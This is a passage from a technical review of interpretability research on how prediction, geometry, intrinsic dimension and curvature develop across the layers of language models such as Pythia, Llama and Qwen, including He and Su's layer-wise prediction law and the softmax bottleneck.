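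Lombardo and colleagues also fitted smooth hump-shaped curves to the profiles, which explained at least 75% of the variance in every model and over 90% in most. The fit confirms that the similarity rises and falls, but it gives no evidence of sharp boundaries. Their trained lens also improves continuously across both boundaries. In Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance matrices drifted mostly smoothly once the two high-variance directions were removed, and that a lens trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too.

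The measurements that don't involve a lens are stronger evidence of changes near the two ends. The effective rank of the hidden states peaks near the first boundary, and the updates become much longer in the last phase. But the longer updates may also explain part of the similarity profile, because they change the hidden state more, so the lens has to change more from one layer to the next. An untrained model would be a useful control because it has the same additive structure but hasn't learned to predict anything.

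The change in the Qwen2.5 shares is harder to attribute to the method. If all models had the same smooth profile stretched to different depths, every phase would grow in proportion to the model's depth. But in Qwen2.5 the last phase keeps the same number of layers, so the shape of the profile must change with the model's depth. Still, similarity alone doesn't measure how much the prediction improves at each layer. The improvement could be the same at every layer even if the subspace moved a lot at some layers and hardly at all at others.

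### Finished models only

All eight models are fully trained, so the study can't show when the three phases appear during training or whether they change as the loss falls. The phases might exist by step 1,000, when the write matrices of Pythia-410M are most closely aligned with the unembedding, or they might develop much later. Lombardo and colleagues also don't relate the phases to the models' losses, so it is unknown whether models with a longer middle phase predict better than others of the same size.

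The OLMo-2 checkpoints would allow such a test, and a similar project shows that it is practical. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a data release on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains Jacobian lens measurements at layer 20 for 24 checkpoints. It covers only one layer at most checkpoints, so it can't show phases of depth, but it does show that the identity matrix can make lenses look misleadingly similar. Any lens for a residual stream includes this matrix, because the stream carries each vector forward to the next layer. Along fixed random directions, the average cosine between the lenses of a randomly initialised model and the finished one was 0.509. After the identity was subtracted, it was 0.008, and similarity to the finished model then rose steadily across the checkpoints. Lombardo and colleagues' A_ℓ already leaves out the identity, so their measure would avoid this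 problem at earlier checkpoints too.

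## Whether prediction improves evenly from layer to layer

Lombardo and colleagues found that trained lenses recover more of the final prediction from deeper layers, but this doesn't show whether all layers contribute equally. In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) report that every layer reduces the error in predicting the next token by about the same factor. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) report a sharp switch after about two thirds of the layers. Before the switch, they could change a model's answer by altering its hidden states for words in the question, but after it they had to alter the hidden state from which the model produces the answer.

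Both measurements can be right, because information about an answer can be readable from the hidden state at earlier layers than those where changing the state changes the answer. He and Su's broader conclusion that all layers are equally important has much less support.

### Predicting a token's number

A tokenizer's vocabulary is a numbered list. He and Su take the number x of the token that comes next and try to predict it from the hidden state h with a linear regression, x̂ = w · h + b, which they fit separately at each layer. Their error measure is the prediction residual,

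PR = Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average number and the sums run over all positions in a set of texts. PR is 1 if the regression does no better than always guessing the average, and 0 if it is always exactly right. The proposed law is

PR_ℓ ≈ ρ^(ℓ−1) PR_1,

with a decay ratio ρ between 0 and 1. The logarithm of PR then falls by the same amount at each layer.

For GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993. In a 24-layer model with this ratio, PR at the last layer would be 0.993²³, or about 0.85, times its value at the first. The table assumes PR starts at 0.9 and compares the law with a decline by the same amount at each layer.

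| Layer | PR, equal factors | PR, equal amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 6 | 0.869 | 0.871 |
| 12 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| 18 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| 24 | 0.766 | 0.766 |

With a ratio this close to 1, the two columns never differ by more than 0.003, so an exponential decline is nearly impossible to tell from a straight line. The regression also leaves most of the variance unexplained at every layer in this example.

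He and Su tested GPT-1, GPT-2, three generations of Llama, Mistral, phi, and two models that use a running state instead of standard attention, Mamba and RWKV. The correlation between layer number and log PR was between about −0.98 and −0.997, but each model's figure comes from whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation. For the first version of Mistral-7B, the correlation was −0.988 on web text but −0.874 on books. The weakest correlation for any model was −0.850.

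Gains can be uneven even when the correlation is very strong. If the drop in log PR grew steadily over 24 layers until the last drop was three times the first, the correlation would still be −0.99.

### What the regression picks up

In many tokenizers, tokens with low vocabulary numbers tend to be common, because the tokenizer builds its list by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Suppose "cup" is number 5,000, "glass" 5,200 and a rare technical term 40,000. A regression that predicts 5,100 after "She poured the milk into the" is close to both plausible words, although it doesn't distinguish between them. PR may therefore partly measure how well a layer predicts whether a common or a rare token comes next.

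He and Su's own checks support this. When they shuffled the vocabulary numbers, PR still tended to fall with depth, but the law was no longer clear. The same happened when they replaced PR with a measure of how tightly hidden states with the same next token cluster together. In their revised paper, they suggest that the order of the vocabulary may explain why the law depends on PR, but they leave the question open.

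### Training steps and model size

In an untrained Pythia-1B, PR can rise with depth. It begins to decline evenly from layer to layer after about 8,000 steps, or 17 billion tokens. ρ then keeps falling until training converges, so each layer contributes a larger improvement. The write matrices of Pythia-410M are most closely aligned with the unembedding much earlier, at about step 1,000.

Model size has the opposite effect on ρ. In the GPT-2, RWKV and Mamba families, larger models have a lower PR at both the first and last layers and reduce it more in total, but their ρ is closer to 1. A better model can therefore have a lower ρ than its own earlier checkpoint but a higher ρ than a smaller model. Larger models have a higher ρ partly because they usually have more layers. To reach the same total factor of 0.85 in 48 layers, ρ must be 0.9966.

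The lower PR of larger models may also be partly due to the method. He and Su measure the error on the same tokens they use to fit the regression. Even if hidden states of width d were uninformative, a regression on N tokens would explain about d/N of the variance by chance. They use 200 texts of at most 512 tokens from the web collection C4, so this share would be at least 4% at a width of 4,096 and at least 1% at a width of 1,024. The share is the same for every layer of a model, so it can't produce the decline with depth, but it lowers PR more in wide models than in narrow ones.

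### Other measures of progress through the layers

No later study seems to have repeated this test with vocabulary numbers. Most related measurements show that prediction improves with depth, but they do not consistently show that it improves evenly.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) used trained lenses to measure how often each layer of a 12-layer model ranks the actual next token first. Accuracy rose from 9.0% after the first layer to 12.6% after the fifth, then from 19.0% after the seventh to 34.9% after the tenth, and ended at 39.0%. The error rate therefore fell by about 1% of its value per layer between the first and fifth layers, and by about 7% per layer between the seventh and tenth. Despite this uneven improvement, the logarithm of the error rate correlates with layer number at −0.96, which is stronger than many of the correlations He and Su report outside their best text collections.

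*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) found that in Mamba and RWKV, the perplexity of trained lenses (the exponential of their loss) falls at every layer. This supports the view that prediction improves steadily across architectures, but it doesn't show that each layer improves it by the same amount.

Results from the logit lens vary more. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found that in Pythia-160M, the probabilities of words that people used to complete sentences rise gradually from layer to layer, but the pattern differs in GPT-2. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the logit lens's predictions begin to approach the model's final prediction only around the middle layer. The logit lens often fails at early layers, so those layers may still contribute to the prediction.

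Layers can also change the hidden state by similar amounts without improving the prediction evenly. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the hidden states before and after each layer of Pythia-410M. The first and last layers turn the state by nearly 90°, while most middle layers turn it by about 26°. In deeper Pythia models, the average turn in the middle layers shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/depth.

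Liu and colleagues also fitted the losses of about 200 Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained at many sizes. The part of the loss that depends on depth fell approximately as depth to the power −1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3. This fit compares finished models of different depths, whereas He and Su compare layers within one model. Both results can hold because ρ is closer to 1 in larger models, so each layer of a larger model reduces the error by a smaller fraction.

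### Whether layers have separate contributions

He and Su take the equal steps in log PR to mean that each layer contributes equally, so that the middle layer has reached half of the model's ability to predict. But a layer's gain may depend on what earlier layers wrote. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure this dependence. If g_i(h) is what layer i adds to a hidden state h, the joint effect of layer i and a later layer j is

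g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h).

This is the difference layer i's output makes to the vector layer j writes. It is zero if layer j would write the same vector without that output. For larger groups, Kim and Lim run the hidden state through every subset of the layers and subtract everything smaller groups explain.

The joint effects of neighbouring layers grew during training in all seven models and at every group size from two to six. In Pythia-1B, between initialisation and step 64,000, the joint effect of two layers grew from 0.43 to 0.69 times the length of the later layer's update. For groups of six, it grew from 0.06 to 1.38. The value can exceed 1 because it combines updates from different subsets of layers, so it isn't a share of the later layer's update. Removing the joint effects raised perplexity more than removing random vectors of equal length.

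Pythia-1B is also the model in which He and Su followed the law through training. Its readout may improve by the same factor at each layer, but much of what a layer adds depends on the layers before it, so the improvement at one layer does not measure that layer's separate contribution.

### A switch after two thirds of the layers

Haim and McNamee studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is". The 12 months and 12 intervals give 144 prompts. They took the month with the highest logit as each model's answer. Llama was correct on 95% of prompts, Mistral on 85% and Qwen on 70%.

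Their input-centred intervention changes the hidden state at a word in the question. To turn March into May, they average the hidden states at each word over the prompts, subtract the March average from the May average, and add the result to the state at "March". If this works, the answer should move from July to September. They measure how far the logit of September rises relative to that of July.

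The output-centred intervention acts on the last token, where the model produces its answer. Haim and McNamee average the last token's hidden states over prompts that the model answers with September, subtract the average for July, and add the difference. They repeat both interventions at every layer.

The input-centred intervention had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the output-centred one in the last third. In a 32-layer model, the switch would fall at about layer 21. Changing the interval instead of the starting month worked only in the earlier layers.

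These interventions act at different positions, which partly explains the switch. Once attention has carried the information about March to the last token, changing the state at "March" can no longer affect the answer. Before then, the last token's states for July and September are probably similar, so the difference added there is small. Changing the last token's state by the same fraction of its length at every layer would show how much of the switch comes from the size of the intervention.

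Csordás and colleagues found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network at earlier positions barely changed the computation at later positions, but those layers were still important for the prediction at the position where they were applied. The division fell near the middle of that model, so it does not always come two thirds of the way through the network.

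### Angles and lengths

Haim and McNamee then asked whether similar hidden states lead to similar predictions on ordinary text. They compared the states of 1,000 Wikipedia passages at the final full stop, which is the same token in every passage, and at the fourth token from the end, which varies. For every pair of passages, they computed the angle and distance between the states, and a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions. The table shows how the rank correlations of angle and distance with this divergence change with depth.

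| Tokens compared | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical full stops | rises gradually | rises gradually |
| Varying tokens | near zero early, positive in the late layers | no stable relation |

The sharp change therefore appears only for varying tokens, and only in the angles. Distance also depends on length, since

‖X − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖X‖‖Y‖ cos θ.

Two vectors of lengths 10 and 30 that point the same way are 20 apart, while two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60° are only 10 apart. Haim and McNamee conclude that in late layers, the angle between two vectors reflects how similar their predictions are, while their lengths carry information about the token and its context that doesn't determine the prediction.

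The effective dimension of the states, measured by the participation ratio, doesn't show the same switch. For the full stops, the ratio rises and falls in the early layers and then stays roughly stable. For the varying tokens, it often has several peaks.

To test the role of angles directly, Haim and McNamee replaced a state's direction with the average direction for the desired month and kept its length. This changed the answer when they did it at the last token in the late layers, but not when they did it at the words in the question, whatever the layer. Changing only the length did not change the answer at any of these positions or layers.

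Replacing the whole direction failed at the words in the question, but this is weak evidence that direction doesn't matter in early layers. The replacement also deletes whatever else the state contained, while the original intervention left that information in place. Adding the original difference and then restoring the length would be a fairer test. The length test is also weak if states for different months have similar lengths, because the intervention then changes little.

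All three models normalise the last state before the unembedding, as Csordás and colleagues write out for this design. This ensures that the prediction depends on the state's direction and almost not at all on its original length. Haim and McNamee suggest that the length scales all logits and so makes the prediction more or less confident, but the normalisation removes nearly all of this effect in these models.

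The length of the state at earlier layers affects how far later updates can turn it. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a state of length 10 by 27°, but a state of length 20 by only 14°. Length can therefore influence the prediction indirectly, even though each layer normalises the state before using it.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) also supports a link between angles and predictions, but finds that it strengthens gradually with depth. The study gave 12 models words either as one token or split into two, and compared the resulting hidden states and predictions. The link peaked about 95% of the way through the network, then weakened sharply at the last layer. Direction almost completely determines the prediction at that layer, so the correlation is probably weaker because some directions affect the prediction much more than others, as Xu found for distances.

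### How steady improvement and late control can coexist

Suppose the hidden state at the last "the" in the milk sentence already favours containers slightly at layer 8, and a regression can use this information. If attention brings much stronger evidence from "milk" at layer 16, changing the weak signal at layer 8 will hardly affect the final choice. The readout can therefore improve at both layers even though the last position controls the answer only after layer 16.

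Averaging can also turn sharp changes into a smooth curve. If each prediction became readable at a single layer, but that layer differed from token to token, average error could still fall steadily. Individual predictions do settle at very different depths. In *Darkness Visible*, "Lincoln" after "Abraham" ranked first from the first layer, while "second" in a statement about the speed of light ranked first only at the last layer. Gupta and colleagues found that function words and punctuation become readable earlier than nouns and verbs, and that the first token of a factual answer takes more layers than the tokens after it.

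He and Su also found a shift from context to prediction with their own measure. In deeper layers, a regression gets worse at recovering the current and previous tokens and better at predicting the next two. This is a gradual version of the change that Haim and McNamee describe.

### Testing for a real conflict

A fair comparison of the findings would require measuring readout and control on the same prompts, at the same token position. In the calendar task, researchers could train a separate classifier at each layer to predict the model's answer from the last token's state, and measure the classifier's surprisal on new prompts. They could then push the state along the classifier's directions, by a fixed fraction of the state's length, and record the effect on the answer.

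| Readout | Control of the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| improves steadily | appears suddenly, late | information is readable before the model's answer depends on it there |
| improves suddenly, late | appears suddenly, late | the task has a real switch, which averages over ordinary text can hide |
| improves steadily | grows steadily | the reported switch came from comparing different positions or from the size of the interventions |

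None of these results alone would contradict He and Su, who measured ordinary text. Testing their claim that layers contribute equally to next-token prediction would require refitting the readout at each layer on ordinary text, using surprisal instead of vocabulary numbers. If most of the improvement came in the last third of the layers, the claim would be wrong, even if PR still fell evenly.

Refitting the readout at each layer matters because a model's own decoder can make late layers look more important than they are. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) shows this in a 24-layer model that predicts categories from tables of data. Between an early layer and the last, the loss fell from 0.490 to 0.284 with the model's own decoder but barely changed with the refitted readout. Accuracy rose by 7.0 percentage points with the decoder and by 3.4 with the refitted readout.

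Gupta and colleagues ran the closest existing test in language models by exchanging hidden states between tasks. On multiple-choice questions, readout and control changed at about the same depth in most models, which supports a real switch there. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary next-token predictions share a common switch layer.

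## Dimension and curvature measured text by text

Intrinsic dimension accounts for bending in the cloud, and curvature depends on the order of the tokens. Effective rank, the participation ratio and the decay exponent capture neither, because they describe only how variance divides among straight directions. Researchers can compute intrinsic dimension and curvature for a single text, then test whether they differ between texts a model predicts well and texts it predicts badly. A study of four models finds that harder texts have higher intrinsic dimension, but another study finds almost no relation after controlling for text length. Even if harder texts do have higher dimension, the dimension doesn't necessarily fall as a model learns.

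### Counting coordinates from nearest neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. Common estimators infer it from distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the number within a small distance r of any point grows as r^d. In many dimensions the count rises so steeply that the second-nearest neighbour is hardly further away than the nearest. For the ratio μ of these two distances,

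P(μ > t) = t^(−d), for t ≥ 1.

The median ratio is 1.41 for d = 2 and 1.07 for d = 10. The value of d that best fits the ratios of N points is

d = N / Σ_i ln μ_i.

This is the TwoNN estimator, which Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, applied to Pythia.

This number can be far below the effective rank, for example when the points lie on a curved sheet. In one such sheet, each point is set by two numbers, s and t, chosen at random between 0 and 2π. Its coordinates are cos s, sin s, cos 2s, sin 2s, and so on up to cos 10s and sin 10s, followed by the same twenty functions of t. These 40 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the effective rank is 40. But s and t completely determine the position, and the sheet is nearly flat up close, so with enough points the estimator returns about 2.

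Effective rank can also be the smaller number. If one of ten independent directions has nearly all the variance, the effective rank is close to 1, although describing the cloud still takes ten coordinates.

Lee and colleagues recorded the last token's hidden state for 10,000 short sequences from the Pile. Averaged over layers, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance rose by 0.81 for each unit of width, while the intrinsic dimension rose by 0.002. At these rates, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 would add about 2,500 principal components but only about 6 intrinsic dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* similarly reports peak intrinsic dimensions of 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048.

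These estimates are not dimensions in the strict mathematical sense. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, because a layer can't create new coordinates from its input. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, because distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts there. If two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 move to distances 11 and 12, the ratio of their distances drops from 2 to 1.09 and the estimate goes up.

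The estimates also rise and fall across layers much like the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of an effective rank. Intrinsic dimension may therefore be more closely related to the variance spectrum than the curved sheet suggests. It is safest to read an estimate as a description of neighbour distances at a particular scale.

### Harder texts have a higher dimension

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, treated each text as a separate point cloud, with one point per token. They ran the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts from the Pile through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, which all have 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

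They used three estimators. GRIDE generalises TwoNN to more distant neighbours, and in the main results it compares a point's distances to its second and fourth nearest neighbours. TLE uses all the distances among a point's 20 nearest neighbours. ESS uses the shapes formed by 10 neighbours and their centre, since the lines from the centre to the neighbours meet at angles closer to 90° in higher dimensions.

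At each layer, Viswanathan and colleagues correlated the logarithm of a text's dimension with its average surprisal. With the GRIDE estimator, the correlation was positive in all four models from the early layers on. In Llama, the other two estimators gave the same result. The correlation exceeded 0.5 at the last layer of Llama, Pythia and OPT. For OPT, they also report rank correlations of 0.69 when dimension is estimated from the two nearest neighbours and 0.73 when it is estimated from the fourth and eighth. Within each model, the tokens of harder-to-predict texts tend to spread over more dimensions.

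Making a text harder also increases its dimension. Shuffling the tokens of each text had this effect, most visibly at the peak in the early to middle layers, and so did replacing words with random ones. The increase from replacing words was visible with 10% of them replaced and levelled off at around 40–60%.

Viswanathan and colleagues explain the correlation through the output. The unembedding is linear, so the logits have nearly the same dimension as the last hidden states (the logarithms correlate at 0.98 in Llama). They then argue that logits with more dimensions produce less certain predictions. In their idealised case, every way of dividing probability among K tokens is equally likely, and the average entropy of the prediction is

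1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

This is 1.93 for 10 tokens and 4.19 for 100. Entropy is the expected surprisal under the model's own predicted probabilities, and its average over 1,024 tokens is close to the average actual surprisal.

But a higher dimension doesn't have to mean more uncertainty. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, point out that multiplying all logits by a constant leaves their dimension unchanged but can move the prediction anywhere between complete uncertainty and near certainty. The correlation must therefore come from how trained models represent real texts.

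### A conflicting result, and the role of repeated words

Pedashenko and colleagues also find almost no correlation between dimension and cross-entropy once they account for text length by dividing the cross-entropy by the number of tokens. They analysed about 173,000 texts of at least 150 tokens, some by people and some by language models, mainly with Gemma-2-2B and an estimator based on the shortest network connecting the points. Dimension correlated clearly with cross-entropy before the length correction, and some dependence remained afterwards among texts with very low dimension.

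Length can't explain Viswanathan and colleagues' result, because all their texts have 1,024 tokens. The two studies differ in models, estimators and texts, any of which could matter. The Pile contains code and other highly repetitive material, which is easy to predict and might have a low dimension. If so, these texts could account for much of the correlation. Repeating the analysis for each of the Pile's 22 sources would show whether the correlation also holds among texts of the same kind.

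Dimension also varies with genre. In Pedashenko and colleagues' data, scientific and technical texts averaged 7.5 to 8 dimensions, news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9, and opinion and fiction 9 to 10.5. Dimension was higher in texts with a varied vocabulary and lower in texts that repeated words from sentence to sentence.

Repeated words in a sample can distort the dimension estimate. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared 10,000 hidden states for nouns in Qwen3-8B with 10,000 for prepositions. The nouns had the higher dimension, but their sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When each sample contained 25 words with 400 examples of each, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

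The order reverses because hidden states of the same word cluster together. If a word occurs more often than the number of neighbours the estimator uses, those neighbours can all be other occurrences of it. The estimate then reflects how that word's hidden states vary with context. For rarer words, it reflects how the hidden states of different words are arranged. A 1,024-token text contains both kinds of word. Their proportions depend on how repetitive the text is, and repetition also makes a text easier to predict.

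Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because shuffling a text raises its dimension without changing which tokens it contains or how often each appears. Repetition could still account for part of the correlation across different texts.

Shuffling has the opposite effect on a cloud made up of the last tokens of many texts. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the intrinsic dimension of such clouds and increased the number of principal components. So the finding that harder text has a higher dimension doesn't carry over from the tokens within one text to collections of texts.

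### Curvature along a text

Curvature treats the hidden states x_1, x_2, … of a text at one layer as a path. The step from one token to the next is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

c_k = arccos( v_k · v_{k+1} / (‖v_k‖ ‖v_{k+1}‖) ).

A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) has a curvature of 0°. The curvature is 90° if the last point is (1, 1) instead, and 180° if the path returns to (0, 0). Unrelated points in a high-dimensional space give about 120° rather than 90°, because each step leads towards a point and the next step leads away from that same point. Reordering the points changes the curvature but not the intrinsic dimension or the effective rank.

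A straight path might make prediction easier, because the next state would lie roughly where the previous steps point. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. In the middle layers, where paths were straightest, the average of the last three angles before a token had a correlation of about 0.15 with the entropy of the prediction. The relation was consistent but very weak, accounting for about 2% of the variance.

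In Pythia-2.8B, both the straightening and the correlation became clear at about 0.7% of training, or roughly step 1,000. King and colleagues used checkpoints about a factor of ten apart, so they can't tell which came first.

King and colleagues also moved individual hidden states at a middle layer and recorded the change in entropy. Greater curvature went with greater uncertainty only when they moved the state along directions the path had recently taken. Changes in curvature from random movements had no reliable effect, even after they adjusted for their size. Curvature alone therefore doesn't determine how uncertain the model is.

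Curvature doesn't determine the loss either. King and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with an added penalty that made the middle layers' paths either straighter or more bent, and the validation loss was similar in both cases. The models with straighter paths made slightly more confident predictions, meaning predictions with lower entropy. This is possible at equal loss because entropy also depends on how a model divides probability among the tokens that don't come next.

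### Two groups of layers in Pythia

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, tracked curvature and spectral entropy through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, 160M, 410M and 1B, from step 1 to step 143,000. They computed both measures for each of 1,000 sentences and averaged each measure across the sentences. Spectral entropy is based on variance, and its exponential is an effective rank of the tokens in one sentence, computed without subtracting their mean.

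Liu, Ma and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide the layers of Pythia-1B into two groups, based on each layer's values of both measures at all checkpoints. Layers 4 to 15 formed one group, with lower entropy and curvature, and the embedding, the first three layers and the last layer formed the other. The existence of two groups isn't a finding, because the algorithm always returns two, but their membership was stable. Each layer stayed in its group when the researchers left out any one checkpoint, and in at least 92% of runs when they resampled the checkpoints.

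The layers were fairly similar early in training and diverged later. The interquartile range of entropy across layers grew from 0.31 to 0.81, while that of curvature quadrupled, from 0.015 to 0.060. If the angles are in radians, the final spread of curvature is only about 3°. The gap between the two groups stabilized after about step 4,000.

Entropy dipped briefly between steps 8 and 64 and fell further after step 1,000, whereas curvature decreased more steadily. The later fall in entropy began while the effective rank of final states across texts, as measured by Li and colleagues, was still increasing. So the tokens within a sentence can occupy fewer directions while different texts move further apart.

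Liu, Ma and colleagues compared these changes with brain recordings from five people who read the same sentences. They predicted brain activity from each layer's hidden states and scored the predictions in five language regions and in the language network as a whole. In all four models, scores tended to rise over training as curvature fell. Because scores and curvature both change steadily during training, they also estimated how the two were related after accounting for the training step and for constant differences between layers.

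| Model | Correlation of curvature with score over training (median) | Adjusted effect of curvature (median) | Regions with a detectable curvature effect | Regions with a detectable entropy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | −0.79 | 0.02 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Pythia-160M | −0.84 | 0.13 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Pythia-410M | −0.91 | −0.15 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.93 | −0.33 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

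The adjusted curvature effect was detectable in most regions only in Pythia-1B, and its median had the opposite sign in the two smallest models. The entropy effect didn't depend on size in this way, and was detectable in more regions in the smallest model than in any other. Pythia-410M has more layers than Pythia-1B, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain its weak curvature effect. But the evidence for a size trend is weak, because it depends on one run of one larger model, Pythia-1B, which is unusually wide and shallow. Liu, Ma and colleagues also don't measure the loss, so their results can't show whether straighter paths are associated with better next-token prediction.

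### Why a correlation across texts says little about training

Even if harder texts have a higher dimension, the dimension need not fall as training makes all texts easier to predict. The table gives invented values for three texts at two checkpoints of one model.

| Text | Early surprisal | Early dimension | Late surprisal | Late dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
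| C | 6 | 10 | 4 | 13 |
| Average | 5 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

At each checkpoint, surprisal and dimension correlate perfectly across the texts. From the early checkpoint to the late one, the loss falls by 2 and the average dimension rises by 3. Pooling all six pairs of values gives a correlation of −0.38. The correlation across texts depends only on how they differ from one another at a given checkpoint, so adding a constant to every dimension at the late checkpoint would not change it.

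In real models, the sign of the correlation between dimension and surprisal does vary with the comparison. Viswanathan and colleagues contrast their result for OPT with earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who used last tokens and obtained one dimension per collection of texts. Across collections within OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation was 0.51 with one estimator and 0.13 with another. Across a mixture of models and collections, it was −0.46, though this could be chance (p = 0.09).

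Larger Pythia models generally have a lower loss, but Lee and colleagues found that their intrinsic dimension on the Pile is slightly higher. Pedashenko and colleagues also found that it increases slightly with size within model families.

The closest evidence about training again comes from last-token clouds. In Pythia-410M, 1.4B and 6.9B, Lee and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension fell sharply before about step 1,000 and then shifted between layers without a common downward trend. Accuracy on most of their language and reasoning tests began to rise only at about that step, so most of the improvement came after the sharp fall.

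## Whether geometry predicts performance when training is varied

In 2024, two studies of Pythia linked the poor late performance of small models to low effective rank. Both studies used one training run per model size, so they could not show whether the geometry caused the poor performance or something else caused both. Atharva Kulkarni and colleagues addressed this in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* by training 108 small models with different sizes, amounts of data and training settings. A higher effective rank of the unembedding usually came with a lower loss, but little of this relation remained once they accounted for the training settings.

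### Saturation in small Pythia models

Godey and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on 50,000 tokens from the Pile. In models of up to 410M parameters, the loss reached a minimum and then rose, a pattern they call saturation. They also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and training tokens, to the larger models. The final checkpoints of the small models were about 8% worse than this formula predicts. Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ also fell, from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the end of training.

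Van der Wal and colleagues trained each small size ten times, and accuracy dropped between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, so the drop isn't the result of a few unlucky runs. But all ten runs used the same training settings, so we can't tell from them whether those settings are responsible.

Two geometric changes accompanied saturation. The final hidden states of different tokens suddenly began to point in similar directions. The singular values of the unembedding had become increasingly equal during training, until the matrix amplified nearly all directions by the same amount, but then a few directions abruptly came to dominate. The effective rank therefore rose for much of the run before it collapsed.

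Pythia-410M doesn't fit this account well. Its loss also rose late in training, but Godey and colleagues report the change in the hidden states only for models up to 160M parameters, and the reversal in the unembedding only for models smaller than 410M.

### The softmax bottleneck

Godey and colleagues attribute saturation to the mismatch between a small model's width and the size of its vocabulary. Suppose a model of width 1 has three tokens, "cup", "glass" and "mug", whose rows in the unembedding are 2, 1 and 0. A hidden state h gives them the logits 2h, h and 0. The odds of "cup" against "glass" and of "glass" against "mug" are then both e^h, so the model can produce probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1 but not 2:1:1. A model of width 2 could set the two odds independently.

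A probability distribution over V tokens has V − 1 independent log-odds, and a hidden state of width d can control at most d of them independently. Pythia-160M has a width of 768 and a vocabulary matrix with 50,304 rows, so it cannot produce most distributions over its vocabulary. Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in 2018.

Whether the limit on rank matters depends on which next-token distributions real text requires. Godey and colleagues counted which tokens follow each four-token context in several text collections and arranged the frequencies in a matrix. Approximating this matrix at rank 1,000 to 2,000 halved the error, but the error became negligible only at rank 10,000 to 15,000. They also froze several pretrained models and trained new output matrices of limited rank on their hidden states. Performance became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, regardless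 of model size. This threshold closely matches the widths of the Pythia models that saturate, which are at most 1,024.

However, the threshold is less sharp than the results with frozen hidden states suggest. Those states had developed with a full-rank output matrix and could not adapt to a lower-rank one. When Godey and Artzi trained whole models with rank-restricted output matrices, raising the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 still improved the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

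The bottleneck also leaves more freedom than the count of log-odds suggests. Godey and Artzi prove that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. If the token rows lie around a circle, a hidden state that points towards one row favours that row's token, and lengthening the state raises the token's probability from 1/V to nearly 1.

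The remaining tokens are harder to get right. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that a model needs a width of at least 2k to spread its probability evenly over any chosen set of k tokens. By this standard, Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions would suffice for any 256 equally likely tokens. But the proof lets the logits grow without limit, which they can't do in a trained model.

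*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the output-layer bottleneck more directly. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from the Pile and counted which tokens follow each one. Izzo then fitted an unconstrained vector for each context and a shared output matrix, both of width 2,560, the width of Pythia-2.8B. The resulting predictions were far closer to the counts than those of any trained Pythia model, including the largest. The output layer therefore does not prevent Pythia-2.8B from matching its training data on these contexts.

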